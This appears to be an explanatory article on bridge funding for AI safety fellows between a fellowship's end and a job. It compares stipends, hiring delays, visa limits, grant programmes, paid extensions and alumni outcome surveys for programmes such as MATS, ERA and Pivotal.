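# Bridge funding for AI safety fellows between a fellowship and a job

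## Why fellows need money after a fellowship ends

An AI safety fellowship is a fixed-term, usually paid programme that trains people for research or policy work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Many last about three months. Each fellow does a project under a mentor, typically an established researcher at an AI company, a non-profit, a university or a government body. Fellowships seem to be the default way into the field for researchers, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring and training.

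Bridge funding covers living costs between the end of a fellowship and the next step, such as a job, a degree or a longer grant. Most funders do not call their programmes by this name. The money usually comes as a career transition grant (a grant to an individual for study, research or job search while moving into a new field) or as a paid extension of the fellowship.

The main examples are two fellowships, MATS and ERA. MATS, which now stands for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security, began in late 2021 and runs for 12 weeks in Berkeley and London. It reports 631 alumni. Applicants must be 18 by the start date, but they can come from any country and need no earlier experience in AI safety. Projects range from technical experiments to policy, security and biosecurity. ERA runs for 10 weeks in Cambridge, UK, and has tracks in technical safety, governance and the technical side of governance.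 It is also open to any adult and hopes to attract established professionals and doctoral students as well as beginners. ERA's next programme runs from 18 January to 26 March 2027 (Reuben, 2026, *Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2027*). The next MATS programme runs from 19 January to 10 April.

### What stops on the last day

MATS's *Frequently asked questions* lists a stipend of $1,600 a week for 12 weeks, or $19,200, for full-time fellows in winter 2027. MATS also provides housing, travel to and from Berkeley or London, office space, weekday lunches and dinners, and a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month for technical fellows. Unless the fellow wins an extension, all of this ends at the same time. A fellow who wants to stay in Berkeley has to start paying Bay Area rent in the same week that their income stops, and one who is halfway through a set of experiments on large models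 loses the computing budget to run them. The stipend is a grant on which fellows may owe tax, which reduces how much they can save.

ERA pays fellows £10,000 for 10 weeks. ERA's *About the Fellowship* also lists visa support, travel expenses and meals during working hours, but not housing, so fellows presumably pay Cambridge rents out of the stipend and have less left at the end.

The gap does not open for everyone. Of the 63 fellows who attended MATS in the winter of 2023–24, 48% were students, and many of them had a degree to go back to. When MATS asked earlier alumni what stipend they would have accepted, 35% said they would have come for nothing, and some of those who gave low figures explained that they had savings or a job waiting. (MATS itself pointed out the flaw in that survey: people who could not live on the stipend never became alumni.)

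For the cohort as a whole, though, money became more of a worry during the programme. MATS asked fellows at the start and end what stood between them and a career in AI safety. Almost every obstacle became less common, but funding became more common and finished second to a thin publication record, which more than 60% named. MATS found this unsurprising because new arrivals have just received a grant and have little reason to think about the next one. It also suggested that fewer mentors had hired their fellows straight after the programme than in the previous summer, when funding had become less of an obstacle. The second explanation is more telling because it links the worry to how soon a job follows, and several things delay that.

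### Why the next income is slow to arrive

Some fellows need money because their research is unfinished when the fellowship ends. MATS fellows traditionally hand in a research plan midway through the programme, which leaves about six weeks for the bulk of the work. In a review of the extension it ran from April to July 2024, MATS reported that almost all the fellows who stayed on did so to continue their research. They felt they had only just built momentum after what was then a 10-week programme, and they were far from results strong enough to publish. This is the best evidence available on unfinished papers, but it comes from fellows who had chosen to continue, only 16 of whom answered the survey at the end, and it doesn't show how many of the others had finished on time. Conference deadlines can also fall after the fellowship. The 2024 deadline for NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning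 conferences, was 22 May, seven weeks after the extension began, so a winter fellow aiming for it had to write the paper after the main stipend had stopped.

An unfinished paper matters partly because employers look for finished ones. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advert, for research jobs inside the UK government with a deadline of 30 September 2026, lists a record of peer-reviewed publications at top machine-learning venues among its examples of useful experience. Candidates do not need everything on the list, but a fellow with a draft is still in a weaker position than the same fellow four months later with an accepted paper.

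Employers also want to see people work for longer. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and heard that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. This difference matters a great deal to organisations with few senior staff, because they cannot spare anyone to supervise a new hire. A few organisations instead wanted shorter, four-week trials used purely to decide whom to hire. Even so, a fellow can do good work for three months and still leave employers unsure whether they can work independently.

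Hiring can also take months. Apollo Research, which studies scheming and loss of control in advanced AI models, is one of the quicker employers. Apollo Research's *We're hiring* describes an application review, a half-hour call, a take-home task of two hours or a little more, typically three one-hour interviews, and a final conversation with the leadership. Apollo aims for successful candidates to start within three months of applying, so a fellow who applies on the last day of a programme and gets the job at the first attempt may still go three months without pay. Rejected candidates must normally wait six months before applying again. The AI Security Institute warns candidates to expect up to six stages, and successful candidates then need a criminal record check and a security clearance before they can start. Fellows can apply earlier, while they still receive a stipend, but MATS expects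 40 hours of research a week from them, and every work test takes time from their paper.

A 2026 interview study of people moving into AI safety describes a much slower case. The 25 interviewees were 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 organisation leaders and specialists in recruitment and training. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. The process included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with leaders and a work trial, which was more than this person would have expected for a higher position in another industry.

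Eight months is not good evidence of the usual wait for a fellow, because the candidate was senior and the job involved managing people. The professionals in the sample had 15 years of experience on average, and most came to the study through an earlier article on the same subject, which may have attracted people with a grievance. Many fellows are junior, and they have a reference from a mentor whom the employer may know and trust. Employers are probably cautious about hiring fellows too. Seven of the professionals described conservative hiring, with some rounds lasting several months and some employers openly preferring an empty post to the wrong person.

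Suitable jobs also don't always open when a fellowship ends. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation, offers a one-year *Research Scholar* position that typically pays between £75,000 and £95,000 in London and is an attractive next step for a fellow interested in policy. Applications for the 2026 round opened at the end of July and closed on 16 August. If the 2027 round keeps to those dates, someone who leaves MATS on 10 April will wait more than three months to apply, and will then face a written application, a reasoning assessment, at least one paid work test and two interviews. Even a good fellow can therefore have several months of rent to pay before starting a suitable job.

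Visas make the wait harder for fellows from abroad. MATS estimates that roughly half of its fellows are international. For winter 2027, it provides US J-1 exchange visitor visas to fellows who need them for Berkeley, but it offers no visa support for London. GovAI's 2026 summer fellows could get sponsorship for a three-month temporary work visa, according to a listings page, Opportunities for Everyone's *Applications are now open for the Fully Funded GovAI Summer Fellowship 2026*. That visa lasts only as long as the fellowship, which leaves almost no time in Britain to look for work afterwards. In 2024, nearly half of MATS's extension fellows worked remotely, mainly for visa-related and personal reasons.

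The job itself may raise the same problem. Apollo Research sponsors visas for eligible roles. For its *Research Scholar* post, GovAI sponsors visas in the UK but only in exceptional cases in the US, although the 2025 advert offered sponsorship in both countries. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that policy jobs often require living in or near Washington or Brussels, and that some public posts require citizenship or a clearance. Bridge funding can pay a fellow's rent, but it doesn't give them permission to stay in the country where they are interviewing.

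### What a fellow can do in the meantime

A fellow who reaches the last week without an offer can take a job outside the field. This is often realistic for people with technical skills. About a fifth of the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort said that without MATS they would have been working at a technology company on something other than AI safety. The job pays a salary and sometimes provides useful engineering experience, since fellows in 2024 worried about leading AI companies that asked for three to five years of it. But it leaves only evenings and weekends for finishing a paper, and a fellow who stops publishing and falls out of touch becomes harder to recommend.

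Living on savings keeps the whole week free for research and applications, at the fellow's own expense. A fellow who saved half of the MATS stipend would have $9,600 before tax. With living costs of $3,000 a month, that would last a little over three months, about as long as one hiring process at Apollo Research, and leave nothing for a second attempt. People with children, debts or no family to fall back on may not be able to live on savings at all. In the 2026 interviews, three of the people moving into the field said they could afford the move but knew others who could not.

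A doctorate provides income and supervision for years, while a bridge grant lasts only months. But its length is also the main objection to a doctorate. Some MATS fellows in 2024 hesitated to commit to three or four years, which makes sense if one shares Reuben's view, in ERA's announcement, that the next two to three years could be critical. A fellow who finishes in March or April with a doctoral place secured also still needs money for the summer, because most programmes start in the autumn.

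A second fellowship suits someone who needs more experience or another reference, but the dates make it hard to arrange. MATS will run its next summer programme from 1 June to 20 August 2027, starting more than seven weeks after the winter one ends. Applications open on 17 December 2026, before the winter fellows arrive, and in the previous summer round they closed on 18 January. GovAI runs its summer fellowship from 7 June to 27 August, and the deadline was 22 November 2026, two months before either winter programme begins. A winter fellow who realises in March that a second fellowship would help is therefore too late for GovAI's and, if MATS follows last year's timetable, for MATS's too. Even fellows who planned ahead may never finish their old paper, because a new mentor usually means a new project.

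An extension avoids most of these problems. MATS and ERA both fund selected fellows to continue the same project for six months or more. However, extensions leave fellows somewhat dependent on the programme. MATS requires a strong project and the mentor's endorsement, so a fellow whose project failed, or who got on badly with the mentor, has a poor chance of getting one. Mentors usually give less time than before, and some fellows in 2024 felt isolated. If a fellow spends the whole extension on research, it can also postpone the job search without making it any easier.

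The remaining option is a grant from an outside funder, the simplest form of bridge funding. The fellow chooses the project and where to work, but must write a proposal and wait for a decision, which may be a rejection. If funded, they do independent research, which means working without an employer, and often without colleagues, an office or a computing budget unless the grant covers them. Most of the 2024 MATS fellows who were considering this route worried about its stability.

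The same programmes often fund both bridge grants and grants to people entering the field for the first time, but the funder faces a different uncertainty with each. A newcomer asks for money to find out whether they are suited to the work, and the funder has little to go on beyond a CV and a plan. A former fellow has already done the work for about three months, so the funder can ask their mentor how it went and read a draft. With a former fellow, the funder is unsure whether the extra months will make a difference. The fellow might have found a job just as quickly without the grant, or might still have no job when the money runs out.

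## Who gives the grants and on what terms

For several years, a fellow with no job lined up could apply to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). It was part of EA Funds, a group of charitable funds in which donors pool their money and managers choose the grants. The LTFF made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million in total, between 2017 and its closure in August 2026. Many went to organisations, doctoral students or newcomers to the field, but some served as bridge funding, though they were not called that.

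*April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists most of the grants that the fund made from January 2022 to April 2023. One gave a MATS fellow $48,000 to continue research for six months, and another gave $32,000 for a four-month MATS extension in London, so both came to $8,000 a month. Someone waiting to join a US think tank received $12,000 for two months of living costs, or $6,000 a month. Another person received $11,560 for two months to finish a report on AI governance, and that grant's description includes the words "bridge funding".

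The managers based these amounts more on what people could earn than on their rent. For people with little track record, they commonly aimed for about 70% of what the person could earn for similar work in industry where they planned to live. They compared this figure with the request and were more willing to cut a high request than to raise a low one. The aim was to let people change careers without a huge sacrifice while deterring anyone looking for easy money. Grants didn't include health insurance or an office, so $8,000 a month was worth less than a salary of the same size.

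Monthly rates varied a good deal as a result. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) covers the following 11 months. Zhang's published list of grants for that period includes $32,650 for six more months on a MATS project (about $5,400 a month) and $27,892 for a three-month MATS extension (about $9,300 a month).

References mattered a lot. In March 2023, four people who had worked together at MATS received $167,480 for six months, or about $7,000 each a month, to continue a project on detecting dishonesty in AI models. As Bergal and colleagues report, the manager who assessed the request doubted that the method would help much with the wider problem and noted that none of the four had an established research record. Strong references from two researchers, one of them a MATS mentor, made the manager much keener. The same manager recommended $50,000 for a graduate of ARENA,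 a training programme for AI safety engineers, but encouraged the graduate to apply for jobs too, because people are generally more productive inside an organisation. The manager expected the applications to fail because the jobs were so competitive, and thought that independent research would then be a good use of the time.

Between January 2022 and April 2023, the median applicant waited 29 days for an answer, and the fund accepted 37% of applications. Over the next 11 months it accepted 19%, partly because of its own finances. It raised its standard at the end of 2022 as donations to the field fell, and again in 2023 when it ran short of cash. By the summer of 2023 it had put on hold the weakest 40% or so of the grants it would otherwise have approved. A fellow who finished a programme that August therefore faced worse odds than an equally good fellow a year earlier.

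The managers also saved money when an applicant's circumstances changed. One person applied for a year's stipend but found other funding for most of the year before the fund had finished assessing the request, so the fund paid only the remaining $17,000. A master's student who graduated in March instead of June did not need the whole grant. According to Zhang and colleagues, the managers had compared this student with MATS graduates on the borderline for funding, which suggests that they were used to applications from former fellows.

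### What replaced the LTFF

The LTFF still had about $3.7 million when its managers decided to close it. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, gives several reasons and warns that the other managers may not share all of them. Few funders made AI safety grants in 2017, but several now make many, including career transition grants. The managers also had other work they considered more valuable. Parikh also thought that full-time grantmaking gave people too little contact with research and running organisations to form deep views about either.

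The remaining reason directly affects former fellows, because grants to individuals were among those that could create legal complications for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses EA Funds. Parikh had begun to limit what the fund would consider as a result. A new team could have continued under the old name, but Parikh thought that the LTFF's reputation rested on the judgement of particular people and that their successors should earn a reputation of their own.

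The managers set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and similar projects, most of it to go through a new platform called Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million or so went to start the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds runs with a new team. The managers continued to consider applications that were awaiting a decision from the LTFF and, with the applicants' consent, shared them with Lightcone Commons.

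Individuals can apply to EA Funds' new *Transformative AI Fund* at any time. Grants typically range from $10,000 to $150,000, and the fund will support training for researchers. Grants to individuals remain in scope despite the legal complications. But the fund exists mainly to start new projects, and its managers think organisations are scarcer than people, so it probably suits a fellow with a new research idea better than one who needs rent while applying for jobs.

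The Transformative AI Fund has not published a target for how quickly it makes decisions. At its launch, EA Funds declined to give a target until it could meet it, warned of slower answers in the first few months, and said that figures would follow in a quarterly report before the end of 2026. It acknowledged that applicants who cannot get money in time may choose something safer, such as a doctorate or a secure job with less impact.

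Lightcone Commons lets several donors draw on the same pool of applications (Habryka, 2026, *Lightcone Commons*), so a fellow can reach many donors with one form. Applicants describe their work, what they would do with the money, who is involved and the practical details. Evaluators then rank the projects, and donors decide which evaluators to follow and how much to give on their advice. If two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Habryka expected donors to give between $15 million and $25 million in the first round.

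The drawback is the timing of the rounds. The first recommendations were due around 23 October 2026 and the next around 23 January 2027, with payment normally within another month. If rounds continue every three months, the following recommendations will come around 23 April, 13 days after the winter MATS programme ends, and the money may not arrive until late May. The stated deadline is two months before each set of recommendations, so a winter fellow would have to apply for that round by about 23 February, before the programme is half over.

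When a reader objected that people could wait two to five months, Habryka replied that the average would be closer to two and that he hoped to move to monthly rounds in early 2027. Some individuals also have budgets for making immediate grants. These budgets were limited in the first round, but the goal is for most successful applicants to receive at least part of their money within one to two weeks.

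### The two main open programmes

Coefficient Giving and BlueDot Impact are better options for a fellow who needs a predictable answer. Coefficient Giving runs Career Development and Transition Funding (CDTF). BlueDot, a British organisation that also teaches AI safety courses, offers grants in two sizes. The terms below come from Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* and BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* and *Rapid Grants*.

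| | CDTF | Career Transition Grants | Rapid Grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | No stated range | $20,000 to $200,000 | Up to $20,000 |
| Application | Proposal and personal statement of up to 250 words each, budget, CV, transcript | About 45 minutes: recent work, samples, milestones, budget, case for impact | About 15 minutes: plan and budget |
| Decision | Target of six weeks | About two weeks | About five days |
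| Duties | Report other income | Weekly updates, regular check-ins, final report | Completion report within 60 days of the end |

CDTF covers the widest range of uses. Coefficient Giving is open to paying for degrees, unpaid internships, independent study and job searches. One of its nine examples is a management consultant who spends three months exploring options and applying for jobs. None of the nine has just finished a fellowship, but applicants can be at any career stage and in any country. They need to know the subject well and to have thought critically about their plans, even if those plans are unlikely to work out. Staff can sometimes decide in less than six weeks if an applicant explains the urgency.

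A staff member has written on a public forum that CDTF grants are one-off by default and that most cover less than a year. The programme's published terms contain no rule against a second grant, and one past recipient received another for a doctorate. Still, a fellow should plan as if the grant will not be renewed.

BlueDot puts more weight on what applicants have already done, which should help a fellow with a draft paper. Its staff may contact a reference, ask an expert or hold an interview before they decide. Recipients must work on the transition full-time and cannot hold even a part-time job. The weekly updates take some time, but they give a person without an employer somebody to report to.

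The two funders differ most over how much an applicant must need the money. Coefficient Giving wants to fund people who cannot otherwise find enough money, or whose other funding comes with serious restrictions, and it may reject a promising applicant who has equivalent support. At BlueDot, a fellow who could make the transition without a grant can still argue that it would let them start sooner, work full-time instead of part-time, or take on a more ambitious project.

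A fellow who could get by on evening work while finishing a paper would clearly pass BlueDot's test, because the grant would bring the paper forward by months. Under CDTF's stricter test, eligibility depends on whether the evening work counts as sufficient funding. That test should waste less money on people who would have managed anyway, but it's hard to check whether applicants meet it, since they know more than the funder about their alternatives and have a reason to play them down.

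Location can rule out applicants. BlueDot cannot send money to 23 countries and territories, including India, China and Russia, and Habryka describes payments to India and Russia as nearly impossible. A fellow who has to return to India when their visa ends might qualify on merit but have no way to receive the money. BlueDot also generally refuses to fund master's degrees and doctorates, so a fellow who needs money for a degree could try CDTF.

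The two programmes may not be wholly separate chances for applicants. In May 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it would evaluate CDTF applications jointly with BlueDot for several weeks, while keeping the final decision itself. Someone who applied to both programmes at that time may have been judged twice by the same people.

CDTF recommended $6,725,013 in grants from 2022 to 2024, or about $2.2 million a year, according to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). BlueDot has awarded $5.3 million across 84 Career Transition Grants, an average of about $63,000 each. BlueDot does not give dates for these grants, so its yearly rate is unclear.

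### When a job arrives early

Suppose a fellow who will leave MATS on 10 April applies to BlueDot in late March for five months of living costs at $6,000 a month. The request comes to $30,000, so it falls under the Career Transition Grants. If BlueDot takes its usual two weeks to decide, the fellow hears back around the end of the programme. After three months, the fellow has spent $18,000 and finds a full-time job. BlueDot requires the fellow to return the remaining $12,000.

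A fellow who expects a quick job search might ask for only three months of funding, or $18,000. BlueDot handles requests below $20,000 through Rapid Grants, usually decides in about five days, and pays the money all at once. (The limit used to be $10,000, and older accounts may still give that figure.) Living costs are eligible, but $18,000 would be more than five times the average Rapid Grant. BlueDot has made 1,359 of these grants, worth $4.3 million in total, or about $3,200 each.

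If the search takes exactly three months, both grants cost BlueDot $18,000. If it takes five, the fellow with the shorter grant has to find another $12,000 or live on savings for two months. The longer grant protects the fellow against a long search, and under the return rule BlueDot pays for the extra months only when the fellow needs them. This assumes that the fellow reports the job promptly and has not already spent the rest of the grant, for example on a lease paid in advance.

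BlueDot asks for the money back when a recipient secures a full-time role, but a fellow can secure a job weeks before the first payday, especially if the employer is a government body that requires a security clearance. Fellows may want to ask BlueDot before signing whether the grant covers those weeks. The LTFF's grant to the person about to join a think tank covered this kind of wait.

Rapid Grants have no separate rule for recipients who find a job before the grant period ends. Recipients can use the money only for the agreed purpose, and they need written approval for any major change. A fellow who received $18,000 for three months and found work after one month should therefore expect to discuss the remaining $12,000 with the funder.

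CDTF is less predictable. The same fellow would have to tell Coefficient Giving about the salary, and the funder could then reduce or shorten the grant. Fellows must also report part-time work, other grants and fellowships, so the requirement can affect someone who does some paid teaching while still looking for a permanent job.

Tax reduces all these sums. BlueDot treats its money as a grant, not a salary, and leaves recipients to find out what they owe in their own countries. A fellow who needs $6,000 a month after tax may have to ask for more, and should set aside some of each month's money for tax.

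### How much goes to former fellows

None of these funders publishes the share of its money that goes to people who have just finished a fellowship. CDTF's total includes funding for degrees and internships. BlueDot's *Grants* gives a total for each type of grant, but those totals include grants for work on biological threats and grants to people arriving from unrelated careers. EA Funds' *Grants Database* lists 1,591 grants made from 2017 to 2025, and users can filter them by fund, date, recipient and size, but not by what the recipient was doing before the grant.

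In the list of LTFF grants from Bergal and colleagues, seven grants to individuals or small teams were explicitly for work after MATS or for a MATS extension. They total $461,480, just under 4% of the $12.16 million the fund paid out over those 16 months. The true share was probably higher, because many of the published descriptions give only the research topic, and 52 recipients, with $1.41 million between them, asked the fund not to publish their grants.

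## Paid extensions and the record of where fellows go

Most MATS fellows no longer have to find an outside funder when the programme ends, because MATS now arranges the money for them to stay on. For the extension that ran from 1 April to 25 July 2024, fellows had to raise their own money, generally from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy. They also needed a mentor's endorsement and a research plan that satisfied a group of alumni and contractors. MATS supplied research managers and some continued contact with mentors. Fellows who used the shared London office received individual invoices for it.

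MATS now arranges a stipend, housing and computing for extensions of 6 or 12 months. Its advert for the autumn 2026 programme listed an extension stipend of $7,680 a month, plus $8,000 a month for computing. It is unclear whether the stipend includes the housing money. Six months of stipend comes to $46,080, close to the $48,000 the LTFF once gave a MATS fellow for the same period. The LTFF's grants did not include an office.

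The new arrangement also shortens the wait. According to MATS, the extension usually begins about two weeks after the main programme, so a fellow who finishes on 10 April 2027 could expect to be on a stipend again by the end of the month. The decision depends on the mentor's endorsement and on the work fellows submit during the main programme. Reviewers assess that work double-blind, with names hidden on both sides.

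MATS accepts about 80% of the fellows who apply for an extension. In January 2026, it said that about 75% of all fellows continue. If both figures hold for the same cohort, roughly 94 of every 100 fellows apply, 75 continue and 19 are rejected. Few fellows decline to apply, so the extension has become the normal second half of the programme. MATS estimates that extensions account for about 60% of all the time fellows spend there. Its autumn 2026 advert said that over 80% of fellows receive an extension, though that may be a loose reference to the acceptance rate among applicants.

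The fellows who still need an outside grant are those rejected for an extension, and they are probably in a weaker position than the average applicant was in 2024. An outside funder is likely to ask the same mentor for a reference, and will now know that MATS offers extensions to most people who want them.

### Extensions at Pivotal and ERA

Pivotal, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London, offers up to six months of extra funding, mentoring and office space for strong projects. Its advert for summer 2026 said it had accepted about 90% of extension applications in its last cohort, and called extensions a substantial part of what the fellowship offers. Pivotal limited extensions to two months for its first fellowship on defences against biological threats, also in 2026.

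Older figures for Pivotal are harder to interpret. In late 2025, Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* reported that about 70% of recent fellows had continued on funded extensions. A listing by Harvard FAS Career Services reported instead that 70% of those who applied for an extension received one. In a cohort of 40 with 30 applicants, the first version would mean 28 extensions and the second 21. The later figure of 90% is a share of applicants, so it's unclear how much more generous Pivotal has become.

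ERA offers its top fellows full-time funded positions of six months or more through its Research Scholars programme. ERA's description of the fellowship doesn't give the salary or the number of places, and the phrase "top fellows" suggests a smaller share than at MATS or Pivotal. ERA also provides extra money "in special cases" to support a career transition. This is the closest any of the three fellowships comes to ordinary bridge funding, since it need not depend on continuing a research project. But a fellow can't plan around it without knowing what counts as a special case.

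### What happened to the spring 2024 fellows

The best-documented extension is from spring 2024, when fellows still had to raise their own money. Fifty fellows applied. MATS accepted 36, up from 26 in the previous extension, and nobody dropped out.

Around three-quarters of the fellows published their research in some form, including blog posts and code as well as papers. MATS gives two different figures for how many had a paper accepted, either of which is respectable for four months' extra work. Its summary says that 57% of those who published had a paper accepted at a conference, which would be about 43% of all the fellows. Later, MATS says that 57% of the whole cohort published a peer-reviewed paper.

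The career results are less encouraging. MATS reached 18 of the 36 about five months after the extension ended. Eleven (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, four (22%) were doing some safety-related work, and three (17%) had no job. Six of the 18 were doing independent research and four were working on doctorates. One had co-founded a safety organisation, Decode Research, and another was building skills at a company outside the field.

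It is unclear how many had found jobs at safety organisations. MATS reports 6%, or one person, in its summary, but later reports that about 17%, or three people, found work at "established orgs". The larger group may include employers outside AI safety. The follow-up found one person in a non-safety technical job at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced AI models). Adding that person and the one building skills in industry to the single safety hire would make three. MATS does not explain the difference, and the lower figure is safer to use for safety organisations.

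Most of the fellows had hoped for something else. Towards the end of the extension, 16 of them told MATS their plans. Almost all wanted to join an existing organisation, and many aimed for a frontier lab. MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join a frontier lab and then did. Several had tried, and at least one of them was among the unemployed. Plans for a doctorate worked out better, and two fellows got their first choice by starting or continuing one. One fellow who got a job at a safety organisation thought they probably wouldn't have got it without MATS.

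MATS treated the three unemployed fellows as a partial failure of its own efforts to prepare fellows for life after the programme. It counts any paid position as employment, including one in academia or on another programme, so these three had no paid position of any kind five months after the extension and eight months after it began. MATS said common causes included a lack of backup plans, the difficulty of moving from supervised research to industry, and gaps in skills or experience. It proposed offering regular career coaching during the extension and identifying at-risk fellows, such as those with visa problems, earlier. All three had already received four months of the kind of support that bridge funding is supposed to provide, but the extra research time had not led to jobs for them.

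Three people are too few to support a general rate, and half the cohort did not answer. The unemployment rate would have been 8% if all 18 who did not answer had found work, and 58% if none had. Neither extreme is likely, but MATS acknowledged that those who answered may not represent the rest. The bias could be in either direction, because fellows might ignore a survey if they are busy with a demanding new job or embarrassed at not having one.

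### The alumni surveys and the 80% figure

A larger survey covers fellows from the first four MATS programmes, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. In early to mid-2024, MATS received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control (making AI systems do what people intend, or limiting the damage if they don't). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS added these two figures to get its headline figure of 78%.

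The sum combines people with very different levels of security. An employee has a salary, while an independent researcher may be living on savings or a grant that ends in three months. Some people prefer to work alone. One respondent had about ten project ideas and planned to pursue them independently, starting with the quick ones. Another had spent years applying for any AI safety job compatible with their circumstances, and had tried working on short-term grants but found it too stressful. MATS did not report how many of the 29% resembled each of these respondents. In the 2024 extension study, several fellows were continuing independent research while they looked for permanent positions, so for some it was a fallback.

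Just over half of the 72 had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Among those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. This rate is fairly good, but it excludes people who failed at the first stage or never applied. When MATS asked alumni what would help them now, 39% named job recommendations, even though the most recent cohort had finished the year before.

At the survey's response rate, the 72 replies imply about 157 alumni in total. Of these, 56 (36%) were known to be doing safety research, alone or with an employer. The true share was surely higher, since many of those who didn't reply must also have stayed in the field, but the survey can't show how much higher.

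MATS later said, in an advert for its summer 2026 programme, that about 80% of its alumni "now work directly in AI safety/security". In its autumn 2026 advert, it limited the claim to alumni who graduated before 2025. The 80% may rest on better data than the survey did, because MATS said in 2024 that it was looking up where each former fellow worked, mostly from public information. But MATS doesn't explain in either advert how many people it traced or whether it counts independent researchers.

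Leaving out recent graduates is reasonable if the aim is to measure who stays. Many of them are still on extensions of up to a year, and counting those people as employed in AI safety would make the programme look better than it is. But the figure also leaves out the months for which bridge funding exists. Someone who left MATS in 2023 and lived on savings for ten months before joining a safety organisation counts as a success, just like someone who started work within days.

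ERA does not publish a comparable rate. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* has 12 testimonials and a list of 27 former fellows at places such as the AI Security Institute, GovAI and RAND, out of more than 200 people ERA has supported. One of the 27 is listed at GovAI but appears at Microsoft in a profile on the same page. The list shows that ERA fellows can reach good jobs, but not how often they do, because ERA chose the names.

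### Fellows who do another fellowship

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, an analysis of 647 LinkedIn profiles, is the widest comparison between programmes. It covers nine fellowships that could plausibly lead straight to a job, including MATS, ERA, GovAI and Pivotal, and counts how many people had done another AI safety fellowship before or afterwards.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Another fellowship before | Another fellowship after |
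|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 33 (15.1%) | 15 (6.9%) |
| GovAI | 118 | 15 (12.7%) | 12 (10.2%) |
| Pivotal | 67 | 8 (11.9%) | 10 (14.9%) |
| ERA | 84 | 8 (9.5%) | 17 (20.2%) |
| All nine | 647 | 80 (12.4%) | 72 (11.1%) |

Clay thought that the overall figure of 11.1% did not look "enormously efficient", since none of the nine programmes is meant to be much more advanced than the others. ERA stands out because a fifth of its fellows went on to another fellowship, about three times the share at MATS. Clay concluded that ERA may work as a feeder for other programmes. Consistent with this, Clay found 13 direct moves between ERA and GovAI and six between ERA and MATS, counting both directions.

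Clay attributes the low figure at MATS to the programme's prestige, but its extensions may also contribute. A fellow with another 6 or 12 months of funding for the same project has little reason to apply elsewhere, while an ERA fellow without a Research Scholars place might join a second programme partly to pay the rent. One reader of the analysis wondered how many people return mainly for the money and would be better off with a grant. As far as the published data show, nobody has asked them.

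Others saw nothing wrong with repeat fellowships. One reader described a fellowship as career transition funding combined with mentoring. Some people need about three months of this and others about six, the reader argued, so a second fellowship means only that the transition took longer. Another reader, who had found that about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before, compared repeat fellows to students who take several internships before they graduate.

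This is a fair defence of a second fellowship that adds something, such as a move from technical work to policy or a mentor who can vouch for the fellow to different employers. It is weaker if the second programme repeats the first. A repeat fellow also takes a place that could have gone to a newcomer, and Pivotal accepts only about 3% of applicants. A bridge grant, by contrast, takes no mentor time. Neither the reply nor Clay's table shows whether the extra months go to people who need more training or to people who are ready for a job and can't find one.

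Clay estimates that the profiles cover only between a third and a half of all alumni, because the analysis could include only people who had listed the fellowship on LinkedIn. Those who left the field may be less likely to list it. Some people were still on a fellowship and had not had the chance to do another, which pushes the 11.1% down, and fellows may leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles. Clay also estimated that about 80% of these alumni were working in AI safety, in line with the MATS figure. That estimate came from a quick exercise with AI tools and personal judgement about what counted as safety work, and Clay presented it only as a rough indication. Both figures are rough and may miss the same people, so their agreement is not strong evidence that either is right.

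### The missing comparison

Even a complete record of where fellows went would not show what would have happened without the money. MATS has asked alumni a similar question about publications. In the 2024 survey, 78% answered that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. That total combines "possibly" with "probably", which is a much stronger answer. The question was also about the programme as a whole, so the answers don't separate the effect of the extra months from that of the mentor, the office or the other fellows.

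The 14 applicants whom MATS turned down for the spring 2024 extension are the obvious comparison group, but MATS did not report what became of them. If most had found safety jobs by December, the extension would look less necessary. The comparison would still somewhat overstate the extension's benefit, because those 14 had weaker plans, no endorsement or no funding, and might have done worse anyway. A better test would follow only the applicants just above and just below the cutoff for acceptance. But MATS now accepts about 80% of applicants, so few people in any one cohort fall just below the cutoff, and MATS would have to combine several years of results.

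Another approach would be to compare fellows from before and after MATS began to arrange the money itself. If the money makes a large difference, more of the later fellows should still be in the field after two years. But the number of jobs, the number of fellows and the selection process all changed over the same period, and any of these changes could produce the same result. Clay has asked for collaborators on the counterfactual question and reports that the leaders of several fellowships have said they strongly want an answer.

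## Do the grants keep talent or prolong a queue?

Funders have to decide whether to pay for bridge grants without knowing how many recipients would have stayed in AI safety anyway. The right decision depends on why fellows are out of work. A grant can keep a good candidate in the field if they have run out of money shortly before a suitable job comes up, but if the field has too few jobs, it mostly pays people to wait for them.

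### The case for the grants

Someone who has just finished a fellowship is much closer to useful work than a newcomer, and replacing them would take three months of another mentor's time. Mentors are scarcer than applicants, so covering the fellow's living costs for five months at $6,000 a month may well be cheaper than training somebody else. The fellowship was the expensive part, but that money is gone whatever happens next, so it is not in itself a reason to spend more.

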